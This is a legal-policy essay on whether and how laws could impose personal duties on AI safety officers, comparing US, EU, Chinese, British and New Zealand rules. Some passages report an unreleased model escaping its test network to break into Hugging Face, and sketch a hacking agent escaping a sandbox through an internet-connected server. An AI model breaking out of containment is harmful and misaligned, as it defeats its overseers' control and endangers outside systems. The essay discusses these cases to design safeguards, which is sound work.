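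The section on responsibility in that document assigns the duties to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the European Union's code, under its board's oversight. The head of preparedness appears only in a list of people who may propose changes to the text. The section refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that describes the Safety Advisory Group for more detail on how OpenAI decides about releases. A lawyer for the state could argue that this reference makes the appendix enforceable too. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the company deliberately kept the two documents separate.

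SB 53 singles out safety staff for protection. Its whistleblower clause covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling a manager, the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

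Legislators have described these employees in order to protect them, but I doubt that the same description would work, as it stands, for imposing duties on them. A protective clause can be loose because covering a few extra people does little harm. A penalty that applied to everyone who "manages" a risk would reach junior testers who have no control over a release.

### The provisions that legislators dropped

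California had earlier come closer to personal duties. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Earlier drafts also required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so anyone who signed a certificate they knew was false could have been prosecuted. The perjury clause covered only lying about precautions, which is much easier to define than failing to take them. Legislators removed it in August 2024 after the industry objected.

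New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version also required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The developer pays any penalty, which can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An employee who reports a danger can rely on New York's general whistleblower law, which covers disclosures to a supervisor or a public body.

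Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office for a federal bill on the same subject groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related state statute.

### Europe's list of jobs

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An individual can in principle be a provider, but only by putting a model on the market herself, so a provider's employees do not count as providers.

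The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is more detailed about people. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter contains a commitment to allocate responsibility for systemic risk at all levels of the organisation:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
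- The executives who run research and product development own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them.
- An internal auditor or someone in a similar position gives the board assurance that the arrangements work.

The executive who monitors the risk must not also run the business activities that produce it. Kaplan's double role at Anthropic would probably not have met that condition on its own. The Code also commits companies to giving the people in these posts enough staff, money, information and computing power. These conditions address two of the previous section's worries, about an overseer's independence and resources.

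This is the best available description of who should do what in an AI company, and a legislature that wanted to bind individuals could start from it. At present a chief risk officer who neglects her part faces no consequences, because the company made the commitment and the Commission deals with the company. Outsiders may not learn who she is. OpenAI's public document identifies the board of its Irish company but no individual executive, although it is only a summary and the full version may well name posts.

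The Code also asks companies to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

### Managers under Chinese law

China comes closer to binding identifiable people. Since 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. These details include who is responsible for algorithm safety. The Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to designate someone responsible for network security.

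Those rules put the responsible person's name on record, and other provisions set the penalties. If an operator neglects its duties under the Cybersecurity Law and then refuses an order to correct the problem, the authorities can fine both the company and the managers directly responsible, even if no damage has occurred. For serious violations of the Personal Information Protection Law, the authorities can fine the managers directly responsible up to one million yuan and temporarily bar them from senior posts.

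These penalties concern the security of networks and personal data, and don't create a general duty to prevent a model from helping someone build a weapon. The authorities decide afterwards who was "directly responsible", so the person named on the form is not automatically the one penalised. This lets the authorities reach the executive who made the decision, but the person who took the title cannot know in advance what she will be held responsible for.

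### Prison for defying an order

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create federal duties. Much of it resembles SB 53. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours and have a yearly outside audit. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate, using a benchmark that weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks. Each violation would cost a developer up to $1 million for every day it continues.

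This part of the bill does not require a company to appoint a safety officer, but the yearly auditor must assess how the developer has designated and empowered the senior personnel responsible for its framework, so a company that had given nobody the job could expect a bad report. Only people outside the developer would have to sign anything. The lead auditor certifies the results of the audit, and a senior person at the verification organisation certifies that its assessment is accurate and omits nothing material.

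The bill's eighth section is much harsher. It would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer only uses the model internally. A provisional order would normally last no more than 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts with them in the forbidden activity. Anyone bound by an order who violates it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A person who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation, could face a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both.

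Prosecutors could charge an individual, because "person" in federal statutes normally covers human beings as well as companies, and only human beings can be imprisoned.

Suppose the Secretary orders a developer to stop using a model, and the chief executive tells the research team to carry on with a modified copy. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified copies. The chief executive would have directed a violation, and researchers who knew about the order and kept working would have taken part in one, even if the model never did damage. A head of safety who knew the order covered the copy but told the researchers it was exempt might have induced the violation. If she only forgot to check whether they had stopped, she would probably be safe from prosecution, because forgetting is not wilful.

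This breach would carry a prison term even if it caused no harm, but the bill mostly treats the accused fairly. Each order has to describe the restrictions, give a timeline, and describe any corrective action by which the developer can remove the danger, so employees who had read it would know what they must not do. The procedure protects them less well, since the developer can ask for a hearing but the bill doesn't offer one to employees. Nobody can challenge the validity of a final order in an enforcement action, so an employee who believed the order was a mistake would still have to obey it.

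The Chinese fines and the American prison terms avoid the problem of vague duties in a similar way. An official first tells the company what to stop or correct, and an individual faces punishment only if the company carries on. But the official must already know about the danger, and neither rule punishes a head of safety who never looked for it.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the clause targets laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The bill has no whistleblower clause. Members of the public could report incidents to the Commerce Department in confidence, and an employee might use that route, but the bill would not forbid employers from retaliating. California's protection for safety staff might survive, because it concerns how a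 company treats employees. But it would cover less, because it protects, among other things, reporting violations of SB 53, and the federal law would displace many of the duties in SB 53.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put forward a bill with longer prison terms, of up to 20 years.

In Britain, Lord Holmes of Richmond's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, a private member's bill that he reintroduced in March 2025, would have ministers require every business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an AI officer. The officer would have to ensure that the business uses AI in a safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory way. The bill makes clear who holds the duty, but it is a very broad outcome duty. A shop with a customer-service chatbot would need an officer to ensure that the chatbot never treated anyone unfairly, which even the chatbot's developer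 cannot promise. If ministers attached a penalty to that duty, almost every AI officer would be liable to it.

The table compares the main laws, bills and commitments.

| Rule | Status | Who must act | Main duty | What can happen to an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | No fine under the Act |
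| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | No fine under the Act |
| EU AI Act | Commission can fine model providers since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | No fine for a provider's employees |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign | Allocate responsibility for risk at all levels | Nothing |
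| China's Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law | In force | Companies; penalties also reach managers directly responsible | Protect networks and personal data | Fines; in serious data cases, a ban from senior posts |
| FRONTIER Act, most provisions | Bill, July 2026 | Developers | Publish and follow a framework; undergo audits | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Bill, July 2026 | Developers, affiliates and people who knowingly act with them | Obey the order | Civil penalty; up to ten years in prison if wilful |
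| Lord Holmes's bill | Private member's bill, March 2025 | An AI officer in each business | Ensure safe, ethical and unbiased use | Depends on later regulations |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Six technology companies | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Nothing |

### A voluntary accord and a lawsuit

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

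The accord has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited it when announcing agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions to see whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Another, METR, will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Evaluators with this access could notice that someone had skipped a check, but their task is to assess models and safeguards, not employees' conduct.

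OpenAI made the announcement shortly after California sued it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He blamed an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability. The suit is against the company. Somebody at OpenAI presumably had the job of following up each incident, but SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state who.

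## How precisely a preventive duty can be written

Even if SB 53 obliged companies to name the person who follows up each incident, someone would still have to define that person's duties. Vague wording does little harm in a job description, because her manager can explain it, but when a law carries a fine, she must be able to tell from its wording, before she acts, whether she would break it.

### Why punishment needs clear wording

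Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, titled "No punishment without law", forbids a state to convict anyone of something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has also read it as requiring the law to define offences clearly enough that people can work out, with a lawyer's help if necessary, what would make them liable. If nobody can know what a duty requires until a court has decided the first case, the court in effect punishes the first defendant under a rule it made after the defendant acted.

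American courts reach a similar result through the vagueness doctrine, which lets them strike down a penal law if ordinary people would have to guess its meaning. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law under which state contractors could be fined or jailed for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers in the same town paid different wages for the same work, and it was unclear where a locality ended.

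Vague laws also give officials too much power. In 1972 the Court struck down an ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, that counted people who strolled around without a lawful purpose as vagrants. Almost anybody could fall under it, so the police could choose whom to arrest. If AI safety staff had a legal duty to "act responsibly", a regulator could fine the safety officer of a company that had annoyed the government and leave alone an officer elsewhere who had done the same thing.

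The problem also arises when the penalty is the loss of a licence. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) cites an Oregon case in which the state's dental board had no grounds to revoke a dentist's licence for "unprofessional conduct", because the statute did not define the term and no rule forbade what the dentist had done. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has endorsed precise rules in general.

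Courts do not require perfect clarity, though, and they expect more of professionals than of the general public. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), French courts had convicted a supermarket manager of selling medicines illegally, although the legal definition of a medicine did not make clear whether products such as vitamin C counted. The European Court of Human Rights let the conviction stand, partly because people who run a business can take legal advice about its risks. The U.S. Supreme Court likewise tolerates more vagueness in business regulation and civil penalties than in ordinary criminal law.

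A head of AI safety can easily consult in-house lawyers, so she would have little excuse for not doing so. But legal advice helps only if the lawyers can find an answer. A pharmacist's lawyer can look up how courts have treated similar products, while a lawyer asked what "responsible" testing of a new AI agent involves would mostly be guessing.

### Three qualities of a good rule

A rule can be clear but useless, as in Diver's example of a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel. He therefore judges rules by three qualities. A rule is *transparent* if its words have well-defined meanings shared by everyone it addresses. It is *accessible* if people can apply it to real situations without too much effort. It is *congruent* if following it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

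These qualities tend to conflict, as Diver shows with the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose a policymaker wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. A rule banning everyone over 60 is clear to all pilots, but it would ground many who are still safe and may let some dangerous younger ones keep flying. A rule banning any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" sounds much closer to the aim, but people will disagree about what it means. A set of medical tables covering age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours might sort pilots accurately and objectively, but a pilot would struggle to work out the result.

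Compromises tend to recreate the same problems. If the policymaker exempts "reasonably healthy" pilots from the age limit, the limit is no longer clear. If she adds factors such as age, alertness and experience to the "unreasonable risk" rule, they do little to clarify it unless she also specifies how much each one counts.

Diver suggests a way to measure these qualities, though he considers it expensive and imperfect. Researchers could ask a sample of people to apply the rule to hypothetical cases. The more their answers agree, the more transparent the rule is. The more closely their answers match the policymaker's, the more congruent it is, and the less time they take, the more accessible it is. A regulator could test a draft duty for AI safety staff this way by giving twenty safety leads the same ten test plans and asking which ones they could lawfully approve. If their answers split evenly,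 the duty is too vague to enforce with a fine.

California's vetoed AI bill, SB 1047, contained a precise rule that turned out to fit its purpose badly. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that around the time of the veto OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It was a new type of model that reasons at length before answering, so its ability depended less on the computing power used in training.

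The threshold was also less clear than it looked. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer must count the computing power used to generate training data, or count training twice if a run fails and has to restart. If an officer's duty depended on that total, she might not know whether the duty applied to her.

According to Diver, how clear a rule needs to be also depends on its use. Rules that forbid conduct need to be clearer than rules for granting licences, because the public has to follow a prohibition, whereas a licensing rule mainly guides the officials who make the decision. The rule that defines a violation also usually needs to be clearer than the rule that sets the size of the penalty. A regulator could therefore use fairly loose criteria to decide whether someone is fit to be an AI safety officer, and keep some freedom over the size of a fine, but it would need much tighter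 wording for the breach itself.

### When a detailed rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody decides their content. With a rule, a legislature or agency decides beforehand what people must do. With a standard such as "take reasonable care", a court or regulator settles the details after somebody has acted. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the details in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because everybody who wants to comply has to predict what a court would decide, and the court then has to decide it.

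It follows that a rule pays off if people use it often enough. Suppose it costs *R* to write a rule and *S* to write a standard, and each decision costs *r* under the rule and *s* under the standard. Over *n* decisions, the rule is cheaper overall if

*n* × (*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*.

Detailed rules make more sense for a safety team's routine work than for its biggest decisions, because they are used more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed checklist for approving tests costs $2 million more to write than a general sentence about reasonable care, and saves $5,000 in advice and argument each time an officer approves a test. The checklist pays for itself after 400 approvals, which takes eight weeks if five companies each approve ten tests a week. Decisions to release a major new model are much rarer. If the five companies make twenty a year between them, a checklist with the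 same costs and savings takes twenty years to pay for itself, and it would be out of date long before then.

This calculation leaves out mistakes made under either kind of law, which may cost far more than legal advice. Kaplow also observes that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires. That favours rules for a safety officer with little time, provided the rules require the right things.

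Legislatures also choose vague wording to avoid settling disagreements. Diver notes that an open-ended formula becomes more attractive as more people have to agree on a text and as their values differ more. Legislators can all vote for "reasonable", but the officer who applies it then has to settle what they disagreed about.

### Regulating the plan

A regulator who doesn't know which precautions work can require a company to find out. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify regulation by the stage of an organisation's work it targets. It can prescribe what the organisation does, as a specified-act duty would, or what results it achieves, as an outcome duty would. It can also target planning, by requiring the organisation to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow it. For an individual, the equivalent is a process duty, a duty to set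 up, follow and review a procedure for finding and reducing risks.

American food law shows how precisely a preventive duty can be written. Meat inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal most bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry companies to use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The company draws a flow chart of its production and identifies what could go wrong at each stage. It picks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each and specifies how often staff will check it. If a reading is outside the limit, the company has to find the cause, fix it and keep the affected food off the market.

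The company chooses its own limits and methods and doesn't need approval before it starts. Inspectors can examine the plan and the records, and take their own samples. The company can be in violation because its plan falls short of the requirements, even if nobody has fallen ill.

According to Coglianese and Lazer, this approach works best when companies differ a lot and when results are hard to monitor. The results of AI safety work are hard to monitor because a regulator cannot judge a precaution against a once-in-a-decade disaster by counting last year's disasters. One drawback they identify is that people disagree about what counts as good management. An inspector can easily find that a plan is missing, but it is harder to show that a plan is poor.

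### One duty written four ways

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and this one is good at hacking. To measure how good, engineers put it in a closed network with dummy targets and tell it to break in. The danger is that it gets out and attacks real systems, as OpenAI's unreleased model did at Hugging Face. No test may start until an officer approves it. A legislature could write her duty in any of these ways:

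- As an outcome duty: she must ensure that no test gives the agent access to a computer outside the test network.
- As a specified-act duty: before approving a test, she must obtain signed records that an engineer tried that day to reach the internet from inside the network and failed, that the network holds no working passwords for real systems, and that a named person will watch the test and can stop it.
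- As a process duty: she must have a written procedure for finding ways in which the agent could get out, follow it before each test, and review it every three months and after any attempted escape.
- As a reasonable-steps duty: she must do what a competent person in her position could reasonably be expected to do to keep the agent inside the network.

The test could also involve a danger that nobody thought of when drafting the law. The agent needs to install software during the test, so the engineers let it download programs from a company server that is connected to the internet. The engineer's check finds no direct route out, but an agent that takes over the server can escape.

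| Wording | Can she know beforehand what to do? | Is it in her power? | Can an outsider find a breach before any harm? | What happens with the server, which nobody listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome duty | She knows the goal but not the means | Only partly, because the result also depends on the engineers and the agent | Only if the agent gets out and does no damage | If the agent escapes, she is in breach however careful she was |
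| Specified-act duty | Yes | Yes, if she can refuse approval | Yes, by looking for the records and checking them | She has done her duty, and the agent may still escape |
| Process duty | Yes for the steps, less so for how thorough they must be | Mostly, if she has staff and access to the engineers | Yes if the procedure is missing, ignored or overdue for review; hard if it is merely poor | A good search may find it; she is in breach if she skipped the search |
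| Reasonable-steps duty | Only where competent people agree on what to do | Yes, because the standard takes her position into account | Sometimes, but experts may disagree | It depends on whether a competent officer would have asked about the server |

The outcome duty is the worst basis for punishing an individual. A legislature could improve it by specifying an earlier result, for example that the agent sends no traffic beyond the test network. An inspector could then find a breach in the network logs before the agent had damaged anything. But the officer would still be answerable for a result that one engineer's mistake could cause without the officer's knowledge.

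The specified acts give her the best notice. If she approves a test on Tuesday without the password record, she is in breach on Tuesday, even if the network contains no passwords. The process duty handles the server better. Under the food-safety method, she would have to map every connection to the test network, including the one to the server, and set a limit for each, such as no unexpected outgoing requests. She would have a fair chance of spotting the problem if she did this honestly. If she copied last year's map without looking, an inspector could compare it with the network and show that she had skipped the search.

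The reasonable-steps duty is the most flexible, because it can cover dangers that no legislator anticipated. It works well in fields with settled practice, where a court can ask what competent people normally do. Because AI safety has little agreed practice so far, a court would often have to choose between conflicting expert opinions.

All of these wordings also need a clear trigger. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that developers should be able to tell whether a requirement applies to them before they have to meet it, which is difficult when models can gain abilities unexpectedly during training. If the officer's duty applied only to agents "with hacking ability", she might not know that it applied until after the first test, even though she knows least about the agent during that test. A better trigger is something she can see in the test plan, such as engineers instructing an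 agent to break into a computer.

### The FRONTIER Act's benchmark

Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, verification organisations would apply a benchmark far less precise than the list of acts. The bill defines this benchmark, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each.

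The natural way to apply this test is to multiply each benefit and each possible catastrophe by its probability and compare the totals:

Σ *p*ᵢ*b*ᵢ > Σ *q*ⱼ*c*ⱼ

Here *b*ᵢ is the value of a benefit and *p*ᵢ its probability, while *c*ⱼ is the cost of a catastrophe and *q*ⱼ its probability. Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are $20 billion and the only catastrophe considered would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 per cent. An assessor who puts the chance at 1 per cent would pass it and one who puts it at 3 per cent would fail it, but nobody has data that could show which of them is right.

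Suppose the company raises its forecast and now expects $50 billion in benefits. Both assessors would then pass the model, although its safeguards haven't changed. Read literally, the benchmark allows weaker safeguards for a more useful model. That may be defensible as economics, but it would be strange to clear a safety officer of a breach because the company raised its forecast.

The bill is more precise about what counts as a catastrophe. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. But the bill doesn't specify how to compare deaths with money, or whether it matters that the people who benefit are not the people in danger.

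The benchmark resembles the aim of Diver's policymaker, who wanted pilots to retire when the expected cost of accidents exceeded the cost of replacing them. She still had to turn that aim into a rule a pilot could follow. The bill leaves most of this work to the verification organisations. Each must submit a plan describing its proposed metrics and methods, and the Commerce Department must find every element adequate before granting a licence. The plans make the benchmark more concrete, but organisations could use different methods and each developer chooses its own organisation, so two officers who did identical work could get different verdicts.

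Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends leaving technical standards out of the bill. He argues that today's criteria will soon fit new models badly, and that licensed experts can keep their methods up to date. He says it is easy to check whether a developer followed its own framework but hard to judge whether the framework is adequate, just as a professor can quickly see that a student has answered the essay question but has to work hard to judge whether the arguments are sound.

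King's argument supports a system in which experts inspect companies and recommend improvements, but not punishing a person who reached a different judgment from the experts. The bill does not punish people for that. Its penalties apply to failures such as not hiring a verification organisation or denying it access, not to failing the benchmark.

If the organisation finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer then has 14 days to state in writing what it has done or plans to do about them, and the organisation has seven days after that to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory, but the bill itself sets no penalty for declining to make one. If the organisation decides that a model fails the benchmark in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and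 the Secretary can then issue an emergency order.

A legislature that wanted to sanction an individual should therefore attach penalties to the steps around the benchmark rather than to the benchmark itself. The officer who approves tests cannot calculate a model's benefits to the economy, and if she were fined for miscalculating them, she would not have had fair notice of what the law required. But she can hand over the records an assessor requests, answer a recommendation within 14 days, and refrain from falsely reporting that a server has been fixed. The bill places duties of this kind on the developer, and a legislature could assign them to a named person without making them vaguer.

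### The compliance officer for medical devices

European law already gives a named person a list of such tasks. Article 15 of the EU Medical Device Regulation (2017) requires every manufacturer to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person needs either a relevant degree and a year's experience in the field, or four years' experience. Small companies may use someone from outside, provided that person is permanently available to them.

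Before the company releases a device, she must ensure that staff have appropriately checked it under the company's quality-management system. She must also ensure that the technical documents and the declaration of conformity exist and stay up to date, that the company monitors its devices after sale, and that it reports serious incidents to the authorities. For devices in clinical investigations, she must ensure that the company issues a required statement.

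None of these tasks requires her to guarantee that a pacemaker never fails, or to decide whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Other provisions of the Regulation make safety and benefit the manufacturer's responsibility. An inspector can find out whether she has done her job by asking for the record of the check, the current documents and the incident reports. If a document is three years out of date, he can show that something is wrong even if no patient has been injured.

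If several people share the job, the Regulation requires the company to set out in writing who is responsible for what. The company may not put the responsible person at a disadvantage for doing her job properly, whether or not she is an employee. However, Article 15 does not expressly give her the power to stop a release, even though she must ensure that nobody skips the check.

The article is a better model for AI on tasks than on sanctions, because the Regulation leaves penalties to the member states and does not itself set a fine for the compliance officer. The tasks also depend on rules that AI mostly lacks. A medical-device company can follow detailed technical standards, and for riskier devices an outside body audits its quality system. These standards and audits help define what "appropriately" requires. If an AI company could write its own testing procedure with no outside review,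 its compliance officer could complete every task on the list by following a very undemanding procedure.

### Box-ticking

Critics of precise duties argue that people will do what the duty lists and think no further. The law scholar Gabriel Weil makes this case against the precautions in SB 1047 in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024). He argues that nobody knows how to make the AI systems covered by the bill safe, so a company can adopt every recognised practice and still build something dangerous. He wants developers to ask what would make their systems safe, rather than what they must do to keep the attorney general from proving a violation.

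The evidence on safeguards supports him. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), methods for steering and controlling a model while people use it remain brittle and do not yet provide meaningful assurance of safety. Monitoring mainly helps people detect and report a problem, and does not directly reduce the risk. In the example of the hacking agent, this casts doubt on the requirement that a named person watch the test, because an agent can do a lot of damage before someone notices an odd line in a log.

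A general standard doesn't solve the problem either. SB 1047 also required a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and Weil expects it to be extraordinarily difficult to prove that a plan fell short when nobody had yet thought of a better one. He proposes making developers strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. Strict liability makes sense for a company that profits from the risk and can insure part of it, but for an employee it would be the outcome duty again. A legislature can make the company pay for an escape while punishing the officer only for something she failed to do.

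The usual reply to the box-ticking objection is to combine a list of minimum acts with a general standard, as the due-diligence provisions in some workplace safety laws do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends something similar for companies. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper favours safety cases because the field changes quickly and developers know more than regulators. But it suggests that regulators sometimes add specific rules, and turn good practice from earlier safety cases into precise rules for later systems of similar ability. In the example, the first company to discover the problem with the server would describe it in its safety case, and the regulator could then add a check on such servers to every company's list.

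Diver's warning about lists of factors applies here. If the law told the officer to "take reasonable steps, including" three checks, she would know that skipping a check was a breach, but not what else she had to do. If the same penalty applied to both parts, the vague part would bring back the problem of fair notice. The combination works better if the consequences differ. She could be fined immediately for skipping a listed check, while falling short of the general standard could lead first to a notice from the regulator identifying what to change, and to a fine only if she ignored it.

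A notice comes too late for a danger she already knows about, so the law should also forbid her to approve a test while she knows of an open route out of the network. If an engineer warns her about the server on Monday and she approves the test on Tuesday with the route still open, she is in breach, even if the agent never tries to escape. On its own, this clause would give an officer a reason to avoid hearing about open routes. The list of acts should therefore also require her to ask the engineers in writing, before each test, whether they know of any, and to keep their answers.

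She might still formally meet that requirement by sending the same email every week without reading the replies. But any reply that mentioned the server would be in her inbox, and she would find it hard to claim that nobody had told her.

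## Officers' due diligence in workplace safety law

In Australia and New Zealand, a senior manager who never heard about a danger may still be guilty of an offence, because part of her legal duty is to make sure she hears about dangers. The duty comes from section 27 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, a template that most states and territories have enacted, and section 44 of New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015. Both bind her personally, and a court can convict her even if nobody is hurt. Of the laws in force, these are the closest to the duty that a legislature might give a head of AI safety.

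New Zealand took the idea of a due diligence duty for officers from Australia after explosions at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men in 2010. Under the older law, an officer was guilty only if he had directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in or participated in his company's offence. A director who never asked about safety could easily avoid liability. In *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand*, a High Court judgment on the new duty, Gault (2026) recounts that the royal commission on the disaster found the older rule unfit for its purpose.

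Britain still has a rule of the older type. Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, when a company commits a safety offence, a director, manager, secretary or similar officer is also guilty if the offence was committed with their consent or connivance or is attributable to their neglect. Neglect can include failing to look into a danger when the manager should have, so the British rule is broader than the one New Zealand abandoned. But prosecutors must first prove the company's offence, and the section doesn't describe what a careful manager does. New Zealand prosecutors don't have to prove the company's guilt to convict an officer, and section 44 lists steps that officers should be taking all along.

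### Who counts as an officer

In New Zealand, company directors and partners are officers, as is anyone else whose position gives them significant influence over the management of the business, such as a chief executive. People who only advise officers or make recommendations to them are not officers themselves. According to an article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' commentary, health and safety managers are not officers either, because they generally do not take part in the key decisions.

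Australian courts at first took a similarly narrow view of who counts as an officer. In 2015 a court in Canberra dismissed a charge against a project manager after overhead power lines electrocuted a truck driver. The manager ran the site, but he took no part in decisions about the business as a whole or a substantial part of it. Buddle Findlay's *WorkSafe adopts a conservative interpretation of 'officer'* reports that New Zealand's main workplace regulator planned to be just as cautious with local councils, treating only elected members and chief executives as officers.

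Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would probably count as an officer under this definition, since the company's 2025 policy let him decide with the chief executive whether a model was ready for release. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group probably would not, because they only make recommendations. The duty would instead fall on the executive who receives their advice, which seems fair. A specialist who is not an officer still has a worker's duty to take reasonable care not to harm anyone by what she does or fails to do, but the maximum fines are lower.

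### The six steps

An officer must exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its own safety duties. In New Zealand this means the care, diligence and skill that a reasonable officer would exercise in the same circumstances, given the nature of the business and the officer's position. Due diligence includes taking reasonable steps to:

- acquire knowledge of health and safety matters and keep it up to date;
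- understand the company's operations and, in general terms, their hazards and risks;
- ensure that the company has, and uses, appropriate resources and processes to eliminate or minimise risks;
- ensure that it has appropriate processes for receiving information about incidents, hazards and risks, considering it, and responding in time;
- ensure that it has, and carries out, processes for complying with its legal duties;
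- verify that people are providing and using these resources and processes.

The Australian list is very similar. Both lists are open-ended, so this duty takes the "take reasonable steps, including" form and may not give officers fair notice of everything it requires. But most of the listed steps are about systems, which an inspector can ask to see before they fail.

The company's own duty is to ensure the health and safety of its workers, and of others whom its work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". To decide what was reasonably practicable at the time, a court considers how likely the harm was, how bad it could be, what the company knew or should have known about the risk and the ways of reducing it, and whether those ways were available and suitable. It considers cost last, including whether the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test therefore favours safety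 when cost and risk are roughly equal. A company that could cheaply fence off a crane would find it hard to defend leaving it unfenced, even if accidents were rare.

The officer's duty is less direct than the company's. He does not have to take every practicable precaution himself or guarantee that the company complies. As Gault accepts, a company can break the law even though its officer did everything anyone could reasonably expect of him.

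### Offences based on risk

New Zealand grades the offences by how dangerous the breach was and by the offender's state of mind. Australia's model Act uses three similar categories, with penalties that vary by jurisdiction.

| Section of the New Zealand Act | What prosecutors must prove, besides the duty | Maximum for an officer |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | Reckless conduct, without reasonable excuse, that exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury or illness | Five years in prison, a fine of NZ$600,000, or both |
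| 48 | A breach that exposed someone to such a risk | NZ$300,000 fine |
| 49 | A breach | NZ$100,000 fine |

None of these offences requires an injury, whereas South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act punishes executives only after a serious accident. The offences in sections 48 and 49 are also strict liability, but prosecutors must prove that the officer did less than a reasonable officer would have, which protects a careful officer whose precautions fail.

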